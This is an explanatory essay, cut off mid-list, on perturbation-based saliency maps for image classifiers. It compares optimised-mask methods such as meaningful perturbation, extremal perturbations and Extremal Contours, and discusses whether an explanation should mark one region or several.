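# One region or several in perturbation-based saliency maps

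## How an optimised mask explains a classification

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Suppose it receives a photograph of a lawn with one dog at the far left and another at the far right, and "dog" gets the highest score. A saliency map explains this result by marking the parts of the photograph that the score depends on. The map could mark one dog, since one might have been enough for the label, or both, since both are dogs. Another option is to draw two maps, one for each dog, and note that either would do.

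Published methods give all of these answers, but they work in much the same way. They hide parts of the photograph, run the classifier again, and look for the small part that determines the classification. Anyone can check the result by blurring the marked area and reading the new score.

### Scores, masks and perturbations

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, with no upper limit. The softmax function then turns these raw scores $z_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

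$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Either the raw score or the probability can serve as "the score", and the choice matters when there are two dogs. Suppose one dog alone gives "dog" a raw score of 12, both together give it 15, and all the other classes combined affect the probability as much as a single class with a score of 5. The probability of "dog" is then 0.9991 with one dog and 0.99995 with two. The second dog raises the raw score by a quarter but barely changes the probability.

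*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) proposed the optimised mask and used class probabilities. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) switched to the raw class score. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) uses no class score. It compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network describes an image before any final layer turns them into class scores. Its masks therefore show which parts of the image the network's overall description depends on, and these may differ from the parts that the label "dog" depends on.

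A mask $m$ assigns to each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. In the convention used below, 1 keeps the pixel, 0 removes it as far as the method can, and values in between remove it partly. Removal needs a definition, because a classifier expects a full image and will not accept one with holes. Fong and Vedaldi considered three substitutes for a hole: a constant colour, noise and blur. With the first two, the altered image $\Phi(x_0;m)$ is a mixture of the photograph $x_0$ and a filler $r$:

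$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = r(u) + m(u)\,\big(x_0(u)-r(u)\big)$$

The filler is an average colour in the one case and random noise, drawn afresh for each pixel, in the other. Blur needs no filler: each pixel $u$ receives a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$, where $\sigma_0$ is the greatest width, which they set to 10. (Their printed blur formula has $m(u)$ in place of $1-m(u)$, so that it blurs exactly the pixels that the other two perturbations keep. The version above follows Fong and colleagues.)

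Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that every way of removing evidence from an image also adds some. A plain green patch can look like grass to the classifier and so raise the score of "giraffe" or any other class that often appears with grass. With blur, the bigger problem is that evidence remains, especially in pictures of broad, soft shapes such as a seashore or mountains. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, add that when the altered image no longer resembles the training data, nobody can tell whether the score fell because of where the image was perturbed or how. This uncertainty applies to all the masks discussed below.

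### Deletion, preservation and the hybrid

With a score and a perturbation in hand, one can look for the smallest part of the image whose removal makes the score collapse. Fong and Vedaldi named this the deletion game. With $f_c$ for the score of class $c$, the mask solves

$$\min_m \; \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

The first term adds up how much the mask removes, the second is the score that remains, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Fong and Vedaldi's published paper opens with the example of a photograph that the classifier labels "flute" with probability 0.9973. Blurring the photograph under the optimised mask lowers that probability to 0.0007.

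The preservation game runs the other way. One looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high when everything else goes:

$$\min_m \; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

How high the masked image must score is a matter of choice. Fong and Vedaldi describe the aim as a score at least as high as the original image's. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, accept 90 per cent of the original score. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, leave the threshold adjustable and call a part of the image "1-complete" if the classifier labels it with the same confidence as the whole. A stricter threshold tends to require more of the image.

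The two games sound like mirror images, but they test different things: success at preservation shows that a part suffices, and success at deletion shows that what remains does not. With two dogs, preservation can stop at one animal while deletion has to deal with both. Dabkowski and Gal, who speak of the "smallest sufficient region" and the "smallest destroying region", wanted a mask that does well on both counts, and so combined the games. In the simpler notation of Fong and colleagues, their hybrid looks for the mask that maximises

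$$f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) - f_c(\Phi(x_0;1-m)),$$

the score of the kept part minus the score of the rest. Dabkowski and Gal's own version takes the logarithm of the first probability and raises the second to a power below one, which keeps up the pressure on the remaining score even when it is already small. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, put all of this into a single formula with one weight for the score of the kept part and another for the score of the rest. Setting either weight to zero recovers one of the original games.

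### The 2017 objective, term by term

The deletion game on its own does not work well in practice. Neural networks react strongly to certain slight, unnatural patterns, and an optimiser that can freely change thousands of pixels will find them. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's failed examples, the mask lowered the classifier's probability for a maypole from 0.9568 to 0.0000, but it left the pole visible and added sharp artefacts to the sky. In another, the mask added swirls along the rim of an espresso cup. Both masks achieve the game's objective but are useless as explanations.

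Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a smoothness penalty and small random shifts. Their full objective is

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau),m))\big].$$

The first term is the area penalty from before. L1 measures the total amount the mask selects, which is the mask's area when its values are all zeros and ones.

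The second term is the smoothness penalty, total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring mask values differ. For a mask of zeros and ones, TV is the length of the boundary. The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty treats sharp edges relative to gradual ones. If the mask climbs from 0 to 1 along a row of cells in a single jump, it adds 1 to the penalty for any $\beta$. Two steps of one half add 1 in total if $\beta=1$, one half if $\beta=2$, and a quarter if $\beta=3$, Fong and Vedaldi's default. A high exponent therefore favours soft edges, and TV is exactly the boundary length only for masks without them.

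The third term is the class score, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image relative to the mask. Fong and Vedaldi drew shifts of 0 to 3 pixels. These shifts disrupt a pattern that fools the network only when it sits on exactly the right pixels, but they leave a blurred face blurred. Fong and Vedaldi also optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, then enlarged it eightfold and smoothed it, so it could not contain very fine patterns.

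Smoothness was introduced to guard against artefacts. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the same term a different aim, which is to make the mask "produce connected zones". Whether TV pushes a mask towards fewer regions depends on the geometry of the image and on the weights.

The default weights were $\lambda_1=10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2=10^{-2}$. If the area penalty is summed over the 784 cells of the coarse mask, deleting the entire picture adds less than 0.08 to the objective, while the probability can fall by almost 1. The area penalty alone will therefore rarely preserve a cell whose removal noticeably lowers the score. It mostly affects which mask is chosen among those that already bring the score close to zero. Other weights would give other masks, and Fong and colleagues later objected to their own group's formula because score, area and roughness have no common unit, which leaves no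 clear way to compare the masks that different weights produce. Their replacement fixes the area in advance, allows only masks of a guaranteed smoothness, and optimises the score alone.

Both versions search by gradient descent. The program computes whether raising or lowering each mask value slightly would improve the objective, adjusts all the values accordingly, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 such steps, starting from a circle in the middle of the image just large enough to suppress the score by 99 per cent. Fong and colleagues take 1,600 steps, starting with the whole image kept. Each step uses only local information, so the search can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a quite different mask would do better. Stopping on the left-hand dog therefore does not show that the right-hand dog would have done worse.

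It is hard to say in general how often the search gets stuck in a local optimum. Karimzadeh and colleagues started their search from nine places across an image and reached the same object every time, which is reassuring, but only for that image. They also report that starting closer to the main evidence makes the search less prone to local optima, particularly for irregularly shaped objects. Some researchers avoid optimising each mask by gradient descent. Dabkowski and Gal train a second network that outputs a mask in one pass, and Shitole and colleagues divide the image into 49 patches and test combinations of them, carrying the most promising ones forward at each step.

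### Counting regions

Here, a region is a connected component of the selected part of a mask, meaning a set of selected pixels in which a path of selected neighbours connects any two. For a mask of zeros and ones, the number of regions is unambiguous once we decide whether pixels that touch only at a corner are neighbours.

Most optimised masks are soft, and a soft mask has regions only after someone picks a threshold. For example, if high values mean "selected", a mask might reach 0.9 on the left dog and 0.7 on the right one, with a faint bridge of 0.4 across the lawn between them. A threshold of 0.3 gives one region containing both dogs and a strip of grass, 0.5 gives a separate region for each dog, and 0.8 leaves only the left dog. A statement that a method "finds two regions" is therefore incomplete without the threshold. To locate objects, Dabkowski and Gal threshold their masks at 0.5,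 while Phang and colleagues use each mask's average value and then keep only the largest connected component, which discards one of the dogs before scoring. The problem is milder when a mask is nearly binary, and Phang and colleagues found that most of their trained models produced values bunched near 0 and 1.

### Why a mask might have several regions

Several regions in a mask can have quite different causes, and discussions often run them together.

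The image may contain several instances of the class, as with the two dogs, or one instance with separate visible parts, such as a dog behind a tree with its head on one side of the trunk and its hindquarters on the other. In both cases, the regions correspond to something a person could point out in the photograph without knowing anything about the classifier.

Alternative sets of evidence, by contrast, are facts about the classifier. Shitole and colleagues show a photograph of a single goldfinch and three different parts of the photograph, each of which is enough on its own for the network VGGNet to confidently classify it as a goldfinch. They define a minimal sufficient explanation, which this report calls a minimal sufficient set, as a group of patches that keeps the class score above their 90 per cent threshold while no smaller part of the group does. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations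 Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same definition to superpixels (small patches of similar pixels) and also collects as many of these sets per image as its search can find.

Two regions are redundant evidence if each is enough for the class on its own, and joint evidence if they are enough only together. With joint evidence, a single minimal sufficient set consists of two regions. The number of animals in the image doesn't determine which kind of evidence the regions are. Two dogs are redundant evidence if either alone is enough, but they could be joint evidence if, for example, both are small and blurry and neither alone raises the score far enough. The head and hindquarters of the dog behind the tree could also be either.

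The evidence for a class does not have to lie on an instance of it. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlighted a spoon. Blurring a box around the jar of sauce lowered the label's probability from 0.610 to 0.351, while blurring the area the mask had highlighted lowered it to 0.015. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. Counting the objects in a picture therefore does not show how many regions a classifier relies on.

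Researchers hold three views on what the finished explanation should look like. Karimzadeh and colleagues want a single compact region, which is easy to read and compare, and their basic method can produce only that. Others want one mask that covers all the relevant evidence, however many regions that takes. The fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues come closest to this. Shitole and colleagues want several separate explanations, each sufficient by itself, arguing that any single map hides the alternatives.

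## The case for a single compact region

Karimzadeh and colleagues give two reasons for making a mask one compact region. An optimiser that can give the mask any shape may reach its objective by fooling the network, and a simple shape gives it little opportunity to do so. A compact region is also easier for people to read, compare and edit. Both reasons have some force, but they would hold however many parts of the image the classifier relied on, so they support a simple mask without showing that it should be a single region.

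### Masks that fool the network

The worry about fooling goes back to two failed masks in Fong and Vedaldi, one with swirls on an espresso cup and the other with sharp marks in the sky around a maypole. They attribute the failures to training, which teaches a network to tell classes apart in natural photographs but does not determine how it responds to images that would almost never occur. The filler also matters. The maypole mask replaced deleted parts with a constant colour, which makes artefacts easy to produce because it creates sharp contrasts. Blur makes them harder to produce but does not rule them out. The optimiser still found the swirls on the cup, even though that mask had to work with blur, noise and a constant colour.

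Dabkowski and Gal, working in parallel, ran into the same problem. They show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat" and a mask that makes a barely visible change to it. The change stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

Fong and Vedaldi grant that such artefacts reveal something true about the network, but they wanted to know how it behaves on ordinary photographs. They therefore looked for masks with a "simple, regular structure" that an optimiser cannot fit to the network's quirks. This should work because a pattern that fools a network needs particular values at many particular pixels, and a simple shape has few values to adjust. A free mask on an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 adjustable values, Fong and Vedaldi's coarse grid has 784, and a circle has three, two for its centre and one for its radius. If blurring the inside of a circle makes the score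 drop sharply, the most likely reason is that the circle contained something important.

A smoothness penalty also discourages fine patterns, but it does not rule them out. The captions to both failed masks list a non-zero weight for total variation, and the weight for the maypole is $10^{-2}$, the same as Fong and Vedaldi's default. If the captions are right, the penalty alone did not prevent the artefacts, and the coarse grid, the random shifts and the use of blur must do much to prevent them. Dabkowski and Gal report that optimising a mask separately for each image requires a large total variation penalty to prevent artefacts, and that the resulting masks are blurry and imprecise. This is a fair argument for building simplicity into the shape itself.

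A mask is protected against artefacts by having few adjustable values, which is possible even with several simple regions. The risk of artefacts is therefore a weaker argument for using only one region than for limiting the number of adjustable values. Two circles, for example, have only six such values and are hardly better than one circle at imitating a pattern of swirls, whereas a single connected region can carry any amount of fine detail if its boundary is jagged enough.

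Simple shapes are not the only protection either. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, define an explanation artefact as an edge that appears in the explanation but not in the original image. Their method, ShearletX, does not mask pixels. It first breaks the image down into shearlets, which are small elongated patterns of many sizes, positions and directions that add up to the image, and the mask then weakens or removes individual shearlets. For an idealised continuous image, they prove that masking of this kind cannot create a new edge:

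$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat{x}) \subset \mathrm{WF}(x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{x}$ is the masked image, and $\mathrm{WF}$, the wavefront set, records where an image has edges and which way they run.

ShearletX therefore does without a smoothness penalty. Its explanations consist of a few edges, textures and smooth patches, which the method does not require to be connected. Kolek and colleagues object to smooth masks because the pattern that matters to a classifier often overlaps or lies right beside irrelevant patterns, and a smooth mask cannot separate them. The same objection applies to a compact contour. Their theorem covers only edges, and only in the explanation that the reader sees. It does not cover the noise that ShearletX puts in place of the missing shearlets when it queries the classifier, so a network might still be fooled in other ways.

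### What a reader gains

Karimzadeh and colleagues point out that dense masks are often fragmented and that someone has to clean them up before using them. A contour has a centre, an area and an outline, which one can use to compare two explanations. They are thinking particularly of medical imaging, where a radiologist could take the contour as a first suggestion and correct it by hand, which should be less work than labelling a structure pixel by pixel.

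A single contour could plausibly save a radiologist from outlining a lesion by hand, but the paper presents this as a direction for future work, and its experiments involve no radiologists or other readers. The benefit would also be smaller for a scan with two separate lesions, because the radiologist would still have to draw the second outline.

### How Extremal Contours works

The method uses star-convex regions, each of which has a centre from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. A disc and a plump starfish are star-convex, but a ring and a horseshoe are not. The distance from the centre to the boundary in each direction is enough to describe the whole region. Since every direction has exactly one boundary point, the region cannot have a hole or consist of two separate pieces.

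The distance in direction $\theta$ is

$$\hat{r}(\theta) = r_0 + \bar{s}\,\tanh\Big(\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Big).$$

Here $r_0$ is a basic radius, and the sum is a truncated Fourier series of waves that complete $1, 2, \ldots, K$ cycles around the centre. Each complex number $w_k$ sets the height of one wave and the position of its crests. The tanh function and the factor $\bar{s}$ keep the distance between 0.1 and 1, on a scale where the image is 2 units wide.

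Each of the $K$ complex numbers counts as two real ones, so with $r_0$ and the two coordinates of the centre there are $2K+3$ parameters, or 13 for the $K=5$ that Karimzadeh and colleagues used in their tests. With $K=5$ the outline can bulge at most five times. The search starts from a circle of radius 0.5, whose circumference is about 350 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. The shortest wave along it is therefore about 70 pixels long, which is far too coarse for the swirls on the cup.

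Gradient descent needs a mask that changes gradually as the contour moves, so the boundary is soft. For a pixel $p$ at distance $\rho_p$ and in direction $\theta_p$ from the centre, the mask value is

$$m(p) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\tau\,[\rho_p-\hat{r}(\theta_p)]\big)},$$

which is close to 1 well inside the contour, one half on it, and close to 0 well outside. (The printed formula has the opposite sign in the exponent and would select everything outside the contour.) The sharpness $\tau$ rises from 1 to 100 during the search. At first the boundary is so gradual that pixels all over the image influence the gradient, and the contour can move towards distant evidence. By the end, the mask drops from 0.9 to 0.1 within about five pixels, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

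At each step the program makes two altered images, one with the outside of the contour blurred and one with the inside blurred. It computes the network's embeddings of the original image ($e_o$), of the image with the region preserved ($e_p$) and of the image with the region deleted ($e_d$), and combines them in the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{extremal}} = -\cos(e_p,e_o)+\cos(e_d,e_o).$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This is the hybrid of preservation and deletion, using embeddings instead of class scores.

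The full loss adds a penalty on area and a penalty on rapid waves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{extremal}} + \lambda_a\,\alpha_r + \lambda_r\sum_{k=1}^{K}k^2|w_k|^2.$$

The area $\alpha_r$ is a fraction of the image. Its weight $\lambda_a$ is $1/(1-\cos(e_o,e_p))$, capped at 5. The weight is 1 when the similarity between the preserved part and the original is 0, 2 when it is 0.5, and 5 from 0.8 upwards. The search can thus find the evidence before the area penalty reaches its full weight. (The weight falls as the embeddings diverge, which fits the purpose Karimzadeh and colleagues state, although they write at one point that it rises.) The last term, the spectral penalty, penalizes a wave with five cycles 25 times as much as an equally high wave with one, so the contours tend to be round.

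In a variant, the user sets a target area and the method penalizes any departure from it. Repeating the search for targets from 10 to 70 per cent of the image gives outlines that resemble a contour map, with the most important part of the image at the peak. A search takes about 8.6 seconds per image on a 2020 graphics card, compared with 6.1 seconds for the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues.

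### How much detail a contour can safely have

In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) tested how far a single contour resists artefacts as it becomes more flexible. They also draw one closed curve with a Fourier series, but their curve need not be star-convex and may cross itself. In one experiment, they optimised a plain shape on a black background until ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, assigned it to a chosen class. For "ice bear", the classifier's confidence was 1.14 per cent with $K=5$ and 98.86 per cent with $K=25$. With $K$ above 20, the approach succeeded for roughly 90 per cent or more of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on each of the seven networks they tried.

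If a mask has a detailed enough boundary, the classifier may respond to the boundary and not to the part of the photograph inside it. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they used their curves as masks. On a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, raising $K$ from 1 to 8 made the curves more flexible and reduced the preserved area from 18.78 to 4.21 per cent of the image, but the curves also grew thin tails into the background. They attribute the tails partly to the optimisation and more fundamentally to the class information that the shape itself carries. They recommend a moderate setting such as $K=6$, although their tench example already has tails at that value.

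All of these masks were single closed curves, so being in one piece did not prevent the problem, but limiting their detail helped. Karimzadeh and colleagues probably avoid the problem because they use 13 parameters and penalize rapid waves. They also blur the surroundings instead of blacking them out as Wang and colleagues do, which should make the outline harder for the network to detect.

### How the contours performed

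Karimzadeh and colleagues tested their method on 100 single-object photographs from ImageNet and 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects outlined by people. They used it to explain ResNet-50, a network trained with class labels, and DINO ViT-B/16, a transformer trained without them. The most relevant competitor was "Smooth Mask", their name for the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, which can have several regions.

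Their main measure was relevance mass, the share of a map's total positive importance that falls inside the human annotation. They merged multiple annotations of an image into one, so a contour around one of two annotated dogs can score as well as a mask that covers both. The results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were as follows.

| Photographs | Network | Extremal Contours | Smooth Mask |
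|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ResNet-50 | 0.602 (0.537 to 0.666) | 0.514 (0.443 to 0.585) |
| COCO | DINO | 0.652 (0.586 to 0.718) | 0.538 (0.469 to 0.608) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.779 (0.706 to 0.852) | 0.806 (0.738 to 0.874) |
| ImageNet | DINO | 0.814 (0.745 to 0.883) | 0.758 (0.683 to 0.833) |

The contours have the higher average in three of the four comparisons, but the intervals overlap in all four. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference. Because both methods explained the same photographs, an image-by-image comparison would be more sensitive, but Karimzadeh and colleagues do not report one. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, only the DINO result on COCO is significant at the 5 per cent level. I read the table as modest evidence that contours stay on annotated objects better in COCO scenes, and as no evidence of a difference on single-object photographs.

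The abstract makes stronger claims, including a gain in relevance mass of over 15 per cent on DINO. Against Smooth Mask, the relative gain is 21 per cent on COCO but only 7 per cent on ImageNet. The abstract also claims lower complexity than competing methods. Complexity here is the entropy of the map, which is higher when importance is spread more evenly over many pixels. Smooth Mask had the lower complexity in three of the four comparisons, for example 8.655 against 8.990 for ResNet-50 on COCO. For a mask with equal values throughout, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of selected pixels, so these figures correspond to about 5,700 and 8,000 pixels. By this measure, the contours were usually larger than Smooth Mask's explanations. This makes their relevance mass on COCO somewhat more impressive, since a larger region is more likely to extend past the edge of an object. "Compact"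 must therefore refer to the region's shape, not its size.

The faithfulness figures are harder to accept. Faithfulness is meant to measure whether the parts a map marks as important affect the prediction, and Karimzadeh and colleagues report it as a correlation, for ImageNet only. For DINO, the contours score 0.045 in the main table, the best of the five methods compared, and Smooth Mask scores −0.052. The appendix is supposed to repeat these results with confidence intervals, but there the contours score −0.033, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051, and Smooth Mask scores best, at 0.010. The other three methods' DINO values also differ between the tables, and every DINO interval in the appendix includes zero.

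The two tables cannot both be right, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The abstract's claim that the method "maintains positive faithfulness correlations" on DINO agrees with the main table and contradicts the appendix. Karimzadeh and colleagues kept the claim in the abstract when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in January 2026. Even 0.045 would be a very weak correlation, and the interval in the appendix gives no reason to think that the correlation differs from zero. For ResNet-50 the tables agree. The contours score 0.050, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.122, and Smooth Mask scores 0.091, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.153. The tests therefore do not support the idea that restricting a mask to one region makes it more faithful to the network.

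### Photographs with several objects

An obvious objection to a single star-convex region is that it cannot cover two dogs at opposite ends of a lawn without also covering the grass between them. If each dog fills 10 per cent of the image and a contour around both fills 40 per cent, then at an area weight of 5, going from one dog to both adds 1.5 to the loss. The two cosines together would have to improve by at least that much to offset this. The search will probably settle on one dog and may leave the deletion half of the objective largely unmet.

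Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a single contour suits images with one dominant object, and they offer an extension. The user chooses a number $N$, the program optimises $N$ contours at once, and the final mask takes the highest value at each pixel:

$$\bar{m}(p)=\max_{i=1,\dots,N} m_i(p).$$

The loss adds up the areas and spectral penalties of all the contours. It counts the area shared by two overlapping contours twice, so minimizing it tends to spread them out. The only restriction Karimzadeh and colleagues report on where the contours may start is that no two can coincide completely, because they would receive identical gradients and never separate.

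The evidence for the extension is four example images. In three of them, two contours settle on separate objects. The fourth uses four contours, and Karimzadeh and colleagues present it as a failure because the contours do not cover the salient objects. They give no measurements for the extension, so the paper does not show how often it works.

The user also chooses the number of regions in advance, so it is not a finding about the network. Setting $N=2$ produces two contours whether the network relies on one part of the image or five. If the lower limit of 0.1 on the radius applies to every contour, a surplus contour cannot shrink to nothing. It must cover nearly 1 per cent of the image unless it lies partly outside the frame or on top of another. One could increase $N$ until another contour no longer lowers the loss, but Karimzadeh and colleagues do not report trying this.

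The extension helps separate the two ideas behind the position. Four contours with $K=5$ have 52 parameters, still far fewer than the 784 cells of Fong and Vedaldi's grid, so most of the protection against artefacts should remain. But the mask is no longer guaranteed to be a single region. Defenders of compact masks can therefore accept several regions without giving up their best argument, as long as each region is simple.

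Adding more contours does not remove the limits on each contour's shape. A star-convex region cannot follow an object with deep concavities or holes, and it may include pixels that contribute nothing to the classification. The preference for rounded shapes also makes elongated objects difficult, even when several contours are optimised together, as Karimzadeh and colleagues report. They also concede that dense masks do better on fine-grained classes, such as closely related species, where the decisive evidence may be a few small markings.

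## The case for one mask that covers every relevant region

If both dogs on the lawn raise the score and the mask marks only the left one, a reader will probably conclude that the right one did not matter. This reading fits Fong and colleagues' definition of a mask, in which a pixel has a value of 1 if it contributes strongly to the score and 0 if it does not. A 0 on the right-hand dog is therefore an error, even if the left-hand dog scores highly by itself. The same applies to the dog behind the tree if the classifier uses both its head and its hindquarters. A single contour around both parts would also include the area between them, so a mask must be allowed several regions if it is to be right about every pixel.

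"Every relevant region" is only meaningful once we say what the regions are relevant to. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows this with a photograph of an ice-cream sundae. A mask made to preserve the network's embedding of the whole photograph covered both the scoop of ice cream and the chocolate drizzle. The mask concentrated on the scoop when the target was the probability of "ice cream", and on the drizzle when it was the probability of "chocolate sauce". The case for one mask that covers every relevant region is therefore easiest to defend for a single output, such as the score for "dog".

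### Fixing the area and sweeping it

Extremal perturbations, the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, are free in this sense. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, the method looks for the mask of exactly that area that gives the highest class score:

$$m_a = \underset{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\lVert m\rVert_1=a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\; f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of smooth masks. Fong and colleagues repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent and take the smallest area that reaches a target score $f_0$:

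$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x_0;m_a)) \ge f_0\}.$$

The target is the raw score of the unaltered photograph, which is demanding. Suppose each of two dogs fills 10 per cent of the image, and one dog gives a raw score of 12 while both give 15. The best mask of 10 per cent covers one dog and misses the target, so the sweep moves on to 20 per cent, where the mask can cover both. If the target were 90 per cent of the original probability, the sweep would stop at one dog.

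Even the demanding target doesn't guarantee that the mask covers both dogs, because hiding the surroundings can raise the score. In one photograph of a porcupine, preserving about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than preserving all of it. If an image showing one dog on a blurred lawn scores 15, the sweep stops before the mask includes the other dog.

To hold the area at its target during the search, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a reference list $r_a$, in which the first $(1-a)|\Omega|$ values are 0 and the rest are 1:

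$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(m) - r_a\rVert^2.$$

For a mask of ten cells and a target of 20 per cent, two cells at 1 and eight at 0 match the reference exactly, so the loss is 0. Ten cells at 0.2 have the same L1 norm, but their loss is $8\times0.2^2+2\times0.8^2=1.6$. The loss therefore controls the area and pushes the values towards 0 and 1. Its weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search, which makes the area target close to a hard constraint. Sorting discards the positions of the values, so two selected cells have the same loss whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the image.

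Smoothness comes from the way the method builds the mask. The optimiser adjusts a coarse mask $\bar m$, and each cell of it places a bump $k$ on the full image, with a height of 1 at the centre and a gradual fall around it. Ordinary smoothing would average these bumps, which turns an isolated 1 into a faint grey patch. Max-convolution takes the highest bump at each pixel:

$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

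Fong and colleagues prove that a pixel with $\bar m(u)=1$ keeps the value 1, and that $m$ never changes faster than $k$ does. In practice they use a soft maximum, so that more than one cell receives a gradient at each pixel.

The method allows separate regions, but the smoothness of its masks somewhat favours compact ones. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* that the soft boundary keeps the sorted values from matching the reference exactly, which favours short boundaries. Two equal discs have a boundary 41 per cent longer than one disc of the same total area. Regions also have a minimum size, because with the default settings in Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, one fully active cell produces a bump about 46 pixels wide at half its height, or roughly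 3 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel image. An area of 5 per cent barely has room for two. By default, the program computes only one mask, at 10 per cent of the image, so users who want the sweep have to request the other areas and compare the scores themselves.

### What appears as the area grows

The mask for each area is found separately, and nothing forces a larger mask to contain a smaller one, but the masks in Fong and colleagues' examples still tend to grow in a sensible order. At 5 per cent of the image they mark a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and by 20 per cent they cover more of the object. In photographs of impalas and spiders, larger masks combine evidence from several animals. These examples directly support using one mask for every relevant region, because the additional animals raise the score and a mask restricted to one animal would not show this.

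Fong and colleagues also tested how consistently the score rises with mask area. For each ImageNet validation image, they took the masks smaller than the extremal one and checked whether a larger mask always scored at least as high as a smaller one. This held for 98.45 per cent of the images, so they concluded that the network usually integrates evidence monotonically.

This is weaker evidence than the percentage makes it seem, at least if the test used the six standard areas. When the extremal mask covers 5 or 10 per cent of the image, there is at most one smaller mask, so there is nothing to compare. When it covers 20 per cent, there is only one comparison. Of 58 example images in the supplement, 20 have an extremal area of 5 or 10 per cent and another 27 have one of 20 per cent, so for most images the test was probably easy to pass or did not apply. A rising score also does not show where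 the new evidence lies, such as whether it comes from a second dog or from more of the first.

In the supplement, Fong and colleagues address the number of regions more directly. They compare extremal masks with Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks, and write that the older masks "consistently" form "one connected component" and are "unable to identify multiple, distinct objects". In the pictures, the extremal masks pick out separate animals. Fong and colleagues believe the smoothness penalty caused the difference, but the comparison cannot establish this, because the extremal masks explain VGG16 while the older ones explain GoogLeNet, and the masks are compared by eye, without a count of regions.

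### What "extremal" rules out

If the search has found the true optimum at every area, no smaller mask reaches the target score:

$$\lVert m\rVert_1 < \lVert m_{a^*}\rVert_1 \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) < f_0.$$

Fong and colleagues rightly regard this as informative, since we learn from one mask about a whole family of others. But the statement covers only masks in the smooth family and areas that the sweep tried. If 10 per cent falls short and 20 per cent succeeds, a mask of 12 per cent might have succeeded too. A failure at 10 per cent may also mean only that the search got stuck in a local optimum.

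More than one mask of the same area can be extremal. If either dog alone is enough to reach the target score, a mask on the left dog and a mask on the right dog are both extremal, and the method returns one without indicating that the other exists. An extremal mask has several regions when the target score requires them (or when a scattered mask is the best of its size). The method therefore suits joint evidence but can leave redundant evidence unmarked. The deletion version, which Fong and colleagues also offer, would have to remove both dogs to lower the score.

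### Objects behind other objects

Occlusion is another reason to allow several regions. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) point out that a person walking into the scene or dirt on the lens can leave an object visible only in pieces, so the trigger for the label need not be contiguous. They argue that benchmarks rarely test this because the ImageNet photographs were selected to show objects clearly.

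Their tool, CET, ranks parts of the image by responsibility, a concept from the theory of causation. To find the responsibility of a patch, one asks how many other patches must be hidden before hiding this one changes the label. If the smallest such number is $k$, the responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If each dog is one patch and either is enough for the label, hiding the left dog changes the label only if the right one is already hidden, so $k=1$ and each dog has a responsibility of one half. If the label needs both dogs, hiding either one changes it, and each has a responsibility of 1. Grass that never affects the label has a responsibility of 0. Both dogs therefore rank above the grass in either case, as someone who wants all the relevant regions would want.

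Computing responsibility for every pixel is intractable, so CET works from coarse to fine:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier with different combinations of them hidden.
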